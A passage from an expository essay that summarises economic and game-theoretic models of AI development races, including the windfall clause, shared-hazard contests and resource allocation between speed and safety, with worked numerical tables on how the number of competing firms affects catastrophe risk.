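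In the third version, every team's capability is public, and only the gap between the best team and the runner-up matters. The runner-up could catch up by cutting its own safety, but it won't cut so far that winning is worth no more than losing. The leader can therefore stay in front with a safety level equal to the gap divided by *e*. If *e* is 0.5 and the gap is 0.3, the leader chooses 0.6. The runner-up would have to cut its safety below 0.3 to win, but its expected payoff from letting the leader win is already 0.3. The average gap between the top two teams is µ/(*n* + 1), which falls from a third of µ with two teams to a sixth with five. As the gap shrinks, the leader has less room for precautions.

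The chance of disaster in the three versions is as follows.

| What each team knows | If µ is low | If µ is high |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − µ/(*en*), for µ below *en* | 0 |
| Its own capability | 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)*K*), for µ below *K* | (*K*/µ)ⁿ / (*n* + 1) |
| Everybody's capability | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)), for µ below *e* | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹ / (*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ) |

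The next table shows what happens when the number of teams rises from two to five.

| Enmity and µ | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everybody's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% → 80% | 67% → 83% | 67% → 83% |
| *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% → 60% | 33% → 67% | 42% → 67% |
| *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% → 60% | 56% → 72% | 42% → 67% |
| *e* = 0.5, µ = 6 | 0% → 0% | 2.1% → 0.5% | 8.1% → 18.7% |

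These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured µ or *e* for AI. The direction of the changes is more informative. Risk rises with the number of teams in almost all cases, and it is never higher when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own, than when they know some or all of them. The second result surprised Armstrong and colleagues, since one might expect better-informed teams to make better choices.

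### The exception

In one entry of the table, adding teams lowers the risk of disaster. The risk falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five when each team knows only its own capability, *e* is 0.5 and µ is 6.

When the three teams join, each team becomes more reckless at any given capability. With two teams, only those below 1.5 accept any risk, but with five, everyone below 3 does. But the most capable team wins, so there is danger only if all the teams are below the threshold. With two teams, each has a one-in-four chance of being below 1.5, and both are below it 6% of the time. With five teams, each has a one-in-two chance of being below 3, but all five are below it only 3% of the time. The best of five weak teams is also proportionally closer to the threshold than the best of two, so its risk averages one in six instead of one in three.

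At µ = 1 this can't happen, because even the strongest possible team is below both thresholds. The winner of a five-team race is more capable on average than the winner of a two-team race (0.83 against 0.67), but its safety level is a third of its capability instead of two thirds, so the risk of disaster rises from 56% to 72%.

Adding teams lowers the risk only in a narrow range of cases. At *e* = 0.5, five teams are safer than two only if µ is above about 3.8, where the risk with two teams is already about 5%. At *e* = 1, µ has to be above 7.3, where the two-team risk is about 2.5%. Even in these cases, risk eventually rises as more teams enter. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 6, risk is lowest at five teams, then climbs to 3.8% with ten and 46% with twenty, because the threshold keeps rising until almost every team is below it.

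Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging teams to merge. Splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams could somehow forget what they knew about each other's capabilities.

### Sharing the prize

Enmity, *e*, depends partly on how the winner and the losers divide the prize. Because every team gets nothing if there is a disaster, only the ratio between the payoffs for winning and losing affects what teams do. If the winner takes everything and the teams care only about money, *e* is 1. If each loser gets half as much as the winner, *e* is 0.5. If every team gets the same amount no matter who wins, *e* is 0 and no team has a reason to hurry.

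When no team knows any team's capability and µ is 1, halving *e* from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 50% to zero for two teams, but only from 80% to 60% for five. Complete safety requires *e* to be no higher than µ/*n*, so a larger number of teams must share the prize more equally. Two teams could split a fixed prize 67 to 33 and still choose complete safety. With five teams, the winner could take no more than about 24%, with 19% for each of the others.

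Sharing could also attract entrants, since even a team that expects to lose would have something to gain. The model leaves out this effect because it takes the number of teams as given, but its formula can illustrate how large the effect could be. If *e* fell from 1 to 0.5 and three more teams joined the original two as a result, the risk would rise from 50% to 60%.

A team may also feel enmity because it fears what a rival would do with powerful AI, and a share of the rival's profits may not change its mind. The other remedies Armstrong and colleagues suggest, such as building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims, are directed more at that kind of enmity.

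### The windfall clause

A windfall clause is a promise by AI firms to donate a large part of any extremely large future profits. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020 as a way to spread the benefits of AI. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack added it to the race model to see whether it would also make the race safer and whether firms would want to sign.

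In their version, the winner gives away a fraction τ of the prize. Every firm, whether it wins or loses, values a donated dollar at 1 − *w* of a dollar that it keeps. The lower *w* is, the more the firms like the causes that receive the money. The winner's payoff falls to 1 − τ*w*, and the difference between winning and losing falls from *e* to *e*(1 − τ). The firms then behave as if enmity were

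*e*(1 − τ) / (1 − τ*w*)

If *e* is 0.5 and *w* is 0.4, promising to give away half the prize reduces enmity to about 0.31. Promising to give away all of it reduces enmity to zero, and every firm then chooses complete safety.

The donation costs the winner something, so firms sign only if they value the extra safety more. The main example has two firms, *e* = 0.5, µ = 2 and public capabilities during the race. Without a clause, the risk of disaster is 23%, and each firm's average payoff is 0.58. If both firms promise to donate everything, the risk disappears and each firm's payoff is 1 − *w*, so they are better off if *w* is at most about 0.4.

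More rivals make the clause more attractive, because the race without it is worse. With five firms and no clause, the risk of disaster is 45% and the average payoff is 0.33, so firms would accept a *w* of up to 0.67. They would sign even if they liked the causes less than a rival's victory, which lowers their payoff by only 0.5.

Firms that already know who is ahead may also want to sign. For example, when *w* is 0.4, a leader might otherwise choose a safety level of 0.6. If it promises to give away 53% of the prize, its rivals have so much less reason to chase it that it can choose complete safety, and its average payoff rises from 0.60 to 0.79. Bova and colleagues conclude that firms would rarely want to abandon a clause they had signed early, although the leader might ask for a smaller donation.

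In this design the clause takes effect only if every firm signs, so no firm can stay out and still benefit from the others' promises. But a single refusal blocks it, and a refusal is presumably more likely among ten firms than among two. It is also doubtful whether the winner would pay, since Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with such a windfall might have the power to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

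### How much depends on the assumptions

The 2016 journal version recommends acting on the results only if they hold in more realistic models. Later work has relaxed several of the assumptions, but often with only two competitors, which doesn't test the effect of adding more.

The model's most basic assumption is that safety slows a team down. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses the same race model. *Superintelligence 28*, part of an online reading guide to the book, quotes the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who doubted that the model was realistic enough to apply as it stands. He argued, for example, that an AI that works closely with people may need to be safe to be useful. One reader replied that if safety pays for itself, there is little to worry about, so analysis should concentrate on the cases where it doesn't. That is a fair defence of studying the model, but it doesn't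 establish how common those cases are.

The main result depends on the assumption that every capability between 0 and µ is equally likely. This puts a ceiling on capability, and as more teams enter, the best of them end up closer together just below it. If capability instead follows an exponential distribution, which has no ceiling, most teams are weak and a few are far ahead. When nobody knows any capabilities, the gain and the loss from cutting safety then both shrink in proportion to 1/*n*, so twenty teams are as careful as two. The number of teams also makes no difference when all capabilities are public, because the leader's average lead over the runner-up no longer depends on it. How close the leading AI developers are in capability may therefore matter more than how many of them there are.

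In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score is certain to win, as in an all-pay auction. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces this rule with one in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between two states' scores. A number *m* measures decisiveness, meaning how strongly that difference affects the chance of winning. When *m* is very large, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues. When *m* is close to zero, the race is almost pure luck, and neither state takes any risk. Between these extremes, risk always rises with decisiveness if capabilities are unknown or private, and usually does if they are public.

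Luck also limits how much additional teams raise the risk. If we extend the rule for choosing safety to *n* teams that know they are equally capable, each chooses a safety level of *n*/((*n* − 1)*em*), or complete safety if that is more than 1. With *e* = 1 and *m* = 2.5, the risk is 20% for two teams, 50% for five and 56% for ten, and it never exceeds 60%. If luck played no part, the risk would be 100% even with two equally capable teams.

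Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments knew much more about what the work required. The United States went on to test a bomb even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere. The example fits the theory, but the United States had also entered the war in the meantime, which would have made it hurry anyway.

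Teams in the original model choose their safety level once, whereas real developers can change theirs with every release and react to what rivals do. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams decide at each of many steps whether to follow precautions, and they share a fixed benefit in proportion to their speed. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models a race between states, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile holds back from a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader. Firms also choose their pace repeatedly in some 2026 models, such as *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

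Rivals who choose repeatedly can agree to slow down and punish anyone who breaks the agreement, which they can't do if they choose only once. But the number of rivals probably still matters. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, gives the example of an AI that is finished except for six more months of safety work. In a close race, a team that stops to do this work may lose its lead to a less careful one. With more competitors, it is harder for all of them to agree to wait, and more likely that at least one would go ahead without safeguards, even if entry makes no team more reckless. If each team independently had a 10% chance of being willing to go ahead, the chance that at least one was willing would be 19% with two teams and 41% with five.

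The model also takes capability as given, although developers buy much of theirs. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) let each team buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. They solved their model numerically, mostly for two teams, and found that identical teams become safer when computing power gets more expensive, provided that better performance makes safety sufficiently harder to achieve. Both teams then build weaker systems, which are easier to make safe. Entry usually reduces what each firm spends, so it might also lead to weaker, safer systems and offset some of the extra recklessness. Jensen and colleagues keep the number of teams fixed, so their results don't show how large this offset would be.

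Finally, only the winner's system can cause a disaster in the original model, whereas developers that share a market all run their systems. With five teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 2 and no knowledge of capabilities, each team's system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If all five systems ran and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be 67%, even if no team changed its behaviour.

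Teams would probably change their behaviour if the losers' safety also affected the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues modelled this with two states. When both states' safety levels count equally, *e* is 1 and neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, each chooses half the safety level it would choose if only the winner's counted, because each controls only part of the danger. But they didn't vary the number of states. Polborn reaches the opposite conclusion about entry in a share contest in which any firm can cause a catastrophe.

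## Theory: a share contest in which any firm can cause a catastrophe

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes that every firm has a working system when the contest begins, whereas in the race model only the winner's system runs. The paper also assumes that any of these systems can cause a catastrophe that hits all the firms. Under these assumptions, adding a third or fourth firm can make the others more careful.

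Each firm chooses its recklessness *x*, which for an AI developer would mean how much it lets its AI do on its own. A more reckless firm has a stronger product, and its market share follows the usual formula, with *x* in place of effort. Recklessness costs no money, but a catastrophe occurs if any firm's *x* passes a threshold, which is the same for every firm and unknown to all of them. The probability of a catastrophe depends only on the most reckless firm, because if its *x* is below the threshold, so is every other firm's.

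Polborn compares this with the fear in 1942 that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. If the physics had allowed it, any country's bomb could have done it. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, said he would stop if the probability was more than about three in a million, and the calculated probability was slightly lower. Polborn doubts that anyone could know the probability so exactly, because the main uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model. Physicists did sometimes get the model wrong. An early hydrogen bomb released two and a half times the predicted energy because its designers had neglected the effect of one form of lithium.

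### Why all firms are equally reckless

The most reckless firm's system determines the risk, so a more cautious firm can loosen its restraints to the same level and gain market share without adding to the danger. In any equilibrium where firms don't randomise, they therefore all choose the same *x*, even if some fear a catastrophe much more than others do.

That common level is an equilibrium only if no firm wants to exceed it. The firm that values the market most relative to its own loss would be the first to want to, so its preferences alone determine which common levels can be equilibria.

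Suppose there are two firms, each would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe on top of its market share, the risk is proportional to *x*, and *r* = 3. If the market is worth 10 to each firm, the lowest risk possible in equilibrium is 0.7%. If it is worth 100 to one of them, the lowest possible risk is 6.7%. The more cautious firm accepts this risk too, because holding back would lose it customers without making it any safer.

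### Why two firms can be the worst number

Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe, *V* the value of the market and *L* each firm's own loss. If one of *n* equally reckless firms raises its *x* by 1%, it gains about *r*(*n* − 1)/*n*² percentage points of market share, which are worth something only if there is no catastrophe. The same step raises *p* by 1% of its current value, and a catastrophe costs the firm *L* plus its share of the market, *V*/*n*. At the lowest risk possible in equilibrium, the gain and the loss are equal:

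(1 − *p*) × *V* × *r*(*n* − 1)/*n*² = *p* × (*L* + *V*/*n*)

Rearranged, this gives

*p*/(1 − *p*) = *rV*(*n* − 1) / (*Ln*² + *Vn*)

With two firms, *V* = 100, *L* = 1,000 and *r* = 3, the risk of catastrophe is 6.7%. A firm that becomes 1% more reckless raises its share from 50% to 50.75%, which is worth 0.70 on average. It also raises the risk by 0.067 percentage points. Since the firm would lose 1,050 in a catastrophe, its expected loss also rises by 0.70.

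With five firms, the same step gains only 0.48 percentage points, about a third less than before. Each firm now loses 1,020 in a catastrophe, only 3% less. The gain has shrunk much more than the loss, so the firms settle at a lower risk.

Polborn contrasts this with an ordinary harm such as pollution, where each firm suffers a smaller part of the damage as more firms share it. A catastrophe that kills everyone is just as bad for each victim however many others die. Like each firm's spending in the basic share contest, the risk is zero with a single firm, jumps when the first rival enters, and falls as more rivals follow.

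The direction of the effect doesn't require risk to be proportional to *x*. Polborn's general condition uses the percentage by which the chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls when *x* rises by 1%. If the risk rose with the square of *x*, two firms would settle at 3.4% instead of 6.7%.

However, the formula only ensures that a firm can't gain from a small increase in recklessness, and with many firms a large increase may still benefit it. For ten firms, the formula gives a risk of 2.6%. A firm that doubled its recklessness from that level would raise its share from 10% to 47%. It would gain about 35 from the larger share and lose only about 26 from the extra risk, so 2.6% isn't an equilibrium. Polborn also states a stricter test that covers jumps of any size, but uses the simpler formula for the numerical example, and the table applies both.

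| Firms | *r* = 3, small changes only | *r* = 3, changes of any size | *r* = 30, small changes only | *r* = 30, changes of any size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 42% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 6.1% | 39% | 40% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 4.7% | 32% | 38% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 3.4% | 21% | 34% |

The risk still falls as firms enter, but more slowly than the simple formula predicts, especially in a very decisive market. Decisiveness affects the risk much more than the number of firms does. Polborn shows that if the market is decisive enough, all firms drop every restraint, however small the prize is. If a complete lack of restraint would cause a catastrophe half the time, two firms in this example would drop every restraint at *r* = 42.

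The fall in risk also assumes that the newcomer values the market no more than the incumbents do. Suppose two firms value the market at 100, and a third that values it at 500 joins them. With *r* = 3, the lowest possible risk then rises from 6.7% to 22%, because the incumbents match the newcomer. A larger field is more likely to include such a firm.

### When entry makes firms more reckless

Polborn's result assumes that the prize is worth no more to a firm than what it would lose in a catastrophe, which Polborn considers a mild assumption. Someone who valued the two equally would accept a coin toss between winning everything and dying, and hardly anybody would accept that. This argument is convincing for a catastrophe that kills people, but Polborn also applies the model to less severe ones, such as a sudden loss of most traditional jobs. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025)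 discusses an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, after which public pressure leads governments to hold back the whole industry. After such an accident, a firm with no other business would lose its share of the AI market and perhaps little else.

If we keep *L* and *V* general, the formula shows when entry has the opposite effect. Going from *n* to *n* + 1 firms raises the risk if

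*V*/*L* > *n*² − *n* − 1

A third firm therefore adds to the danger if the market is worth more than a firm's own loss from a catastrophe. A fourth adds to it if the market is worth more than 5 times that loss, a fifth if more than 11 times, and a tenth if more than 71 times. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, derives the same expression for AI labs that choose how fast to develop AI.

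The next table uses *r* = 1, for which large jumps never pay if small ones don't.

| Firms | *V*/*L* = 0.5 | *V*/*L* = 3 | *V*/*L* = 10 | No own loss (*L* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.1% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 8.7% | 25.0% | 33.9% | 40.0% |
| 4 | 7.7% | 24.3% | 34.9% | 42.9% |
| 5 | 6.8% | 23.1% | 34.8% | 44.4% |
| 10 | 4.1% | 17.2% | 31.0% | 47.4% |

The worst number of firms is two when *V*/*L* is 0.5, three when *V*/*L* is 3, and four when *V*/*L* is 10. If firms lose nothing themselves in a catastrophe, each new entrant makes them more reckless.

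The reason is that entry reduces both what a firm can gain by recklessness and what it would lose in a catastrophe. Going from two firms to three lowers the gain by 11%. If the market is worth 100 and the own loss is 1,000, each firm's total loss in a catastrophe falls from 1,050 to 1,033. This is a drop of less than 2%, much smaller than the drop in the gain, so the firms become more careful. If the own loss is only 10, the total loss falls from 60 to 43, or by 28%. This is more than the drop in the gain, so the firms become more reckless.

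This explains much of the disagreement with the race model, in which a team loses nothing in a disaster beyond the value of the outcomes it might have enjoyed. It also means that changing each firm's own loss could affect risk more than changing the number of firms. Suppose that four firms share a market worth 100 and that liability for damages raises each firm's own loss from 10 to 100. With *r* = 1, the risk falls from 35% to 13%. Adding the fourth firm increases the risk when the own loss is 10 but reduces it when the own loss is 100.

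A loss that everybody suffers may not deter anyone, however. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two players deciding when to deploy a very powerful AI, where the first to deploy takes nearly everything. If a catastrophe would hurt both players equally no matter who deployed first, the harm lowers the value of going first and of going second by the same amount, so a worse catastrophe gives neither player a reason to wait.

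In Polborn's lowest-risk equilibrium, a firm considers the size of its loss because going further than the others would raise the risk, whereas in Tan's game it does not, because its rival will deploy anyway. Tan's remedies are to make a player that deploys an unsafe system pay damages of at least twice the loss each player suffers in a catastrophe, or to give the loser part of the prize.

### Shares or chances of winning

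Polborn describes a contest with one winner but notes that the formula could also give each firm's share of the benefits. Risk-neutral firms are equally reckless in both cases. The danger to the public is also the same, because every firm's system is already in use, whether one firm wins all the customers or ten firms share them.

The two contests can differ if firms dislike risk, with entry doing less to curb recklessness when firms share the market than when one firm wins it all. Suppose that a firm's satisfaction grows with the square root of what it earns, that its own loss from a catastrophe is far larger than the value of the market, and that *r* = 1. Recklessness is still greatest with two firms if there is one winner, but with three if the firms share the market, where even five firms are slightly more reckless than two. A firm with a third of the market values an extra percentage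 point more than a firm with half of it does, which more than offsets the fewer points it can gain.

### If each firm has its own risk

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* holds that a catastrophic error becomes more likely as the number of developers increases. In Polborn's model it doesn't, because the same threshold applies to every firm, so ten equally reckless firms are no more dangerous than one. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) considers two parties that might each set off a process in which AI systems design better AI systems. He examines both extremes, one where their risks add up and one where they don't, and thinks the truth is probably somewhere in between. Jensen and colleagues take independent risks as the base case in their work on the price of computing power.

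Polborn doesn't analyze independent risks, but we can by changing only this part of the model. An extra percentage point of risk lowers a firm's expected payoff by the same amount when the danger comes from its own system alone, so its decision about whether to become slightly more reckless doesn't change. The formula for *p* still holds, but *p* is now the risk from one firm's system, and the total risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table again uses a market worth 100 and an own loss of 1,000, this time with *r* = 1.

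| Firms | Risk from each firm's system | Total risk, shared threshold | Total risk, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 8.5% |

Each of ten firms is less than half as reckless as each of two firms, but there are five times as many, so the total risk nearly doubles. When *r* is 1 or less, the total rises with every entrant, whatever the size of the prize or of a firm's own loss. Total risk follows the same pattern as industry spending in the basic share contest, because each firm now adds its own risk just as it adds its own spending. In this example, the total never exceeds 9.5%, however many firms there are.

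At *r* = 3, the same calculation would give total risks of 13% for two firms and 23% for ten, but these are not equilibria. Two firms that each ran a risk of 6.7% would each lose 85 on average, counting both their market shares and the chance of a catastrophe. Either could cut its average loss to 67 by reducing its recklessness to zero, even though it would lose all its customers. With a shared threshold, a firm can't cut its loss this way, because its rival's recklessness alone keeps the risk just as high. With independent risks and a decisive market, some firms would have to stay out or choose at random, as they do when spending becomes too expensive in an ordinary contest.

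In an intermediate case, three quarters of the danger comes from flaws that all the systems share and one quarter from each firm's own mistakes. With *r* = 1, the total risk is about 2.9% with two firms, 3.1% with three and 2.8% with ten. In this example, most of the danger has to come from shared flaws for ten firms to be as safe as two.

Other changes to the model can also reverse the result. In a later paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when more firms split a fixed pool of resources, the industry puts more of that pool into speed.

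### Better and worse equilibria

The figures for the shared threshold are all for the lowest-risk equilibrium, but riskier equilibria also exist. If every rival has dropped all its restraints, a firm that keeps its own loses customers without making anybody safer, so complete recklessness is always an equilibrium. In the example with *r* = 3 and two firms, every level of risk between 6.7% and the maximum can also occur in equilibrium. Entry lowers the bottom of this range but not the top.

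Conitzer illustrates the problem using the example of two tenants who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, but if the house is that flammable, a single candle will destroy it. Each tenant would give up candles if the other did. But if one lights them anyway, the risk is already there, and the other may as well enjoy some too. Conitzer finds it odd that anyone would end up in this situation, but suggests it could happen through habit, if both tenants had always lit tiny candles and then only large ones were for sale.

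Polborn expects firms to reach the equilibrium with the lowest risk, based on an argument in Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) about goods that depend on the smallest contribution. In Hirshleifer's example, each citizen of a round island builds the sea wall on one slice of the coast, and everyone's protection from flooding depends on the lowest section. All the citizens are better off if they all build high, so that outcome is a natural one to aim for. Polborn adds that if firms chose one after another, only the best equilibrium would remain.

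Experiments support this for pairs but not for larger groups. *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) collected results from games in which each player picks a number from 1 to 7 and earns an amount that depends on that number and the lowest number in the group. In Weber's version, everyone earns $0.90 if all choose 7 and $0.30 if all choose 1, but a player who chooses 7 while somebody else chooses 1 loses $0.30. The table shows the lowest number in each group in the fifth round.

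| Players in the group | Groups | Lowest number was 7 (best) | Lowest number was 1 (worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 to 16 | 14 | 0% | 100% |

If AI developers behaved like these players, the difficulty of coordinating would far outweigh the benefit Polborn finds. With *r* = 3, going from two firms to six lowers the smallest possible risk from 6.7% to about 4.3%. But if complete recklessness carried a 50% risk, an 80% chance of it would by itself make the average risk at least 40%.

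The comparison is rough, since the players were strangers who mostly couldn't talk to one another, while executives of rival firms can. Weber also found that groups that began with two players and slowly grew to twelve sometimes kept a high minimum, in a few cases the highest, provided that the newcomers had seen the earlier results. When they hadn't, the minimum fell to 1. AI developers that enter today can see what the incumbents have done, but this helps only if the incumbents have been careful.

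An agreement could also help. In *Institution formation in weakest-link games* (Caparrós, Blanco and Finus, 2025), groups of eight could form a voluntary pact that took effect only if everyone who had signed up confirmed it. Each member then proposed a contribution, and the lowest proposal applied to all members, so nobody had to contribute more than they wanted. The pacts stopped the usual slide towards the worst outcome, but the groups still fell short of the best one. If AI developers could leave a pact at will, it couldn't keep risk below the lowest equilibrium level, because below that level each developer would gain by loosening its restraints.

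Firms that can watch each other and change course have another way to stop racing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the more capable of two firms determines the danger to both, while safety research advances at a steady pace. If the danger is moderate, racing and restraint are both equilibria, as in Polborn's model. If it is high enough, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. A firm that is ahead then gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because the danger falls until the rival catches up. The model has only two firms, so it doesn't show whether the leader would still gain by slowing down if there were five.

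### When recklessness costs money

Polborn also considers what would change if raising *x* required investment, as it would if a firm made its AI more dangerous by buying more computing power. Firms that value the market about equally would still match each other, but a firm that values it much less might stay behind. High decisiveness would no longer always lead to complete recklessness.

Polborn gives no figures for this case, but we can extend the example in which the market is worth 100, the own loss is 1,000 and *r* = 1. Suppose the cost is proportional to *x*, and a firm would have to spend 100 to reach the level at which a catastrophe is certain. In the formula, this cost has the same effect as raising the own loss from 1,000 to 1,100, so the lowest possible risk for two firms falls only from 2.3% to 2.1%.

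The cost makes a much bigger difference to the worst equilibria. Matching very reckless rivals now costs a firm money, and above a certain point it saves more by holding back than it loses in market share. With two firms, this rules out every equilibrium with a risk above 20%. With ten firms, it rules out every one above 8.3%, because a firm with a small share gains less by keeping up. With this cost, entry lowers both the lowest and the highest risk that the firms could settle on.

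Some recklessness saves money instead of costing it, as when a developer skips safety tests. If the saving were as large as the cost in this example, the lowest possible risk for two firms would rise from 2.3% to 2.6%. Complete recklessness would again be an equilibrium, because a more cautious firm would lose customers and have to pay for the tests.

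## Models of AI labs that choose between speed and safety

Two models from 2026 assume that a developer must divide its chips and researchers between making its AI stronger and making it safer. In both, the total risk tends to rise with the number of firms. The size of the rise depends on whether a newcomer has its own resources or takes some from the incumbents, and on whether its system adds a danger of its own.

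### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk that its AGI causes a catastrophe. If more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

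There is also a critical number of firms, below which they expect to gain from the arrival of AGI and above which they expect to lose but race anyway.

A simpler model than the one Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use shows how this can happen and leads to the same results. Suppose that safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, and that every firm loses 50 if any firm causes a catastrophe. If a firm puts a fraction *f* of its resources into speed, the probability that its AGI causes a catastrophe is also *f*. The industry would take two years on average to reach AGI if it put all its resources into speed, and proportionally longer if it put in less. Firms discount the future by 5% a year.

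A firm that raises *f* by 1% becomes 1% more likely to finish at any given moment. Finishing now gains it *W* − *U*, where *W* is the average value of winning and *U* is what the firm expects from staying in the race. But its AGI also becomes more dangerous, and a catastrophe would cost the winner 150, because it would lose the prize as well as the 50. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

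*W* − *U* = 150*f*

The table shows the result when firms divide the same total resources equally.

| Firms | Share of resources put into speed (also the risk of catastrophe) | Average time until AGI | Average value of AGI's arrival to each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.7% | 11.3 years | +73 |
| 2 | 27.9% | 7.2 years | +22 |
| 4 | 33.3% | 6.0 years | 0 |
| 8 | 35.9% | 5.6 years | −10 |

With eight firms, winning is worth 46 on average, but each firm wins one time in eight. The other seven times, it faces a 36% risk of losing 50 because of a rival's AGI. Every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that left the race would give up its chance of the prize and still suffer from any catastrophe the others caused.

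Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three economists, gives the same explanation in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of them work. The article suggests this could be why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while racing to build it. It could also give them a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that slows every firm relieves each one of the pressure to keep up.

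In the example, four firms are enough to make the race a losing game. In general, this critical number equals the prize divided by a firm's own loss in a catastrophe, plus two. If each firm lost 100 in a catastrophe instead of 50, the critical number would be three. A larger loss makes firms more careful, but it also lowers the critical number.

### When more resources make firms safer

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that it also lowers the risk of catastrophe when there are fewer firms than the critical number, but raises the risk when there are more. In the example, doubling each firm's resources lowers the risk from 27.9% to 26.8% with two firms and raises it from 35.9% to 36.3% with eight.

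Extra resources affect safety spending by changing *U*, the value of staying in the race. With two firms, AGI is good for a firm on average, and more resources bring it closer. A firm that doesn't win today has a good chance of winning soon, so it has less reason to hurry and puts a larger share of its resources into safety. With eight firms, AGI will probably do more harm than good to a firm that hasn't won yet. More resources still bring AGI closer, which makes winning now more attractive by comparison.

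A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and new capabilities. UChicago Harris also reports that a public AI project that put safety first could make private firms more cautious. In the example, though, doubling every firm's resources lowers the risk by about four percentage points with one firm and only about one with two firms, while going from two firms to eight raises it by eight points.

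A fixed pool describes a merger or a forced break-up well, because the industry keeps the same chips and staff. It may also describe entry over a few months, when the supply of chips can't grow much. But over several years, a newcomer can raise money for chips that nobody would otherwise have bought. If each of the eight firms had as many resources as each of the two, the risk would be 36.6%, almost the same as with the fixed pool, but AGI would arrive after 1.4 years instead of 5.6. That would remove most of the time available for making AI safer.

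### Labs that choose their pace

In Gan's model, every lab has its own computing power, so a new lab doesn't reduce what the others have. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what fraction *x* of its computing power to use for research that makes its AI more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest serves customers.

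A lab that uses 50% for research needs 18 months. For other fractions, the number of months *T* follows from

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/*x*)

Halving research to 25% delays the end by only about four months, to 22.1 months, because a lab's computing power doubles every six months, so a slower lab does more of its work later, with more chips.

In the model, the danger comes from both running a powerful AI and training a stronger one. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers, and a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to 36% of what it would have been. A slower lab reaches each stage with more knowledge but also spends more time there. With the numbers Gan uses, the extra knowledge usually outweighs the extra time, so delay makes the takeoff safer.

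The labs compete for a commercial prize. Each lab's chance of winning is proportional to *e*^(−κ*T*), so it depends on how many months the lab is ahead of or behind its rivals. This is a version of the contest Hirshleifer proposed, in which the outcome depends on the difference between rivals instead of the ratio. Gan sets κ, which measures how decisive a lead is, at 0.075. This gives a lab that is a year ahead of two equal rivals a 55% chance of winning. The labs care only about their average payoff, so they would behave the same way if they split the prize in proportion to their chances of winning it. A catastrophe at any lab destroys everything the labs stand to gain.

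### How much delay a lab will accept

Labs in this model compare the danger they avoid by delaying another month with what they lose by waiting. The value of a month, *M*, is the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the danger. Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard *H*, the sum of each month's risk, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). If *M* is 1%, an extra month lowers *H* by 0.01.

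Suppose that one of *N* equally fast labs speeds up and finishes a month earlier. In the main version of the model, each lab accounts for only 1/*N* of the industry's hazard, so the total rises by *M*/*N*. Since a catastrophe would cost the lab everything it stands to gain, its expected payoff falls by the same fraction:

cost of finishing a month earlier = *M*/*N*

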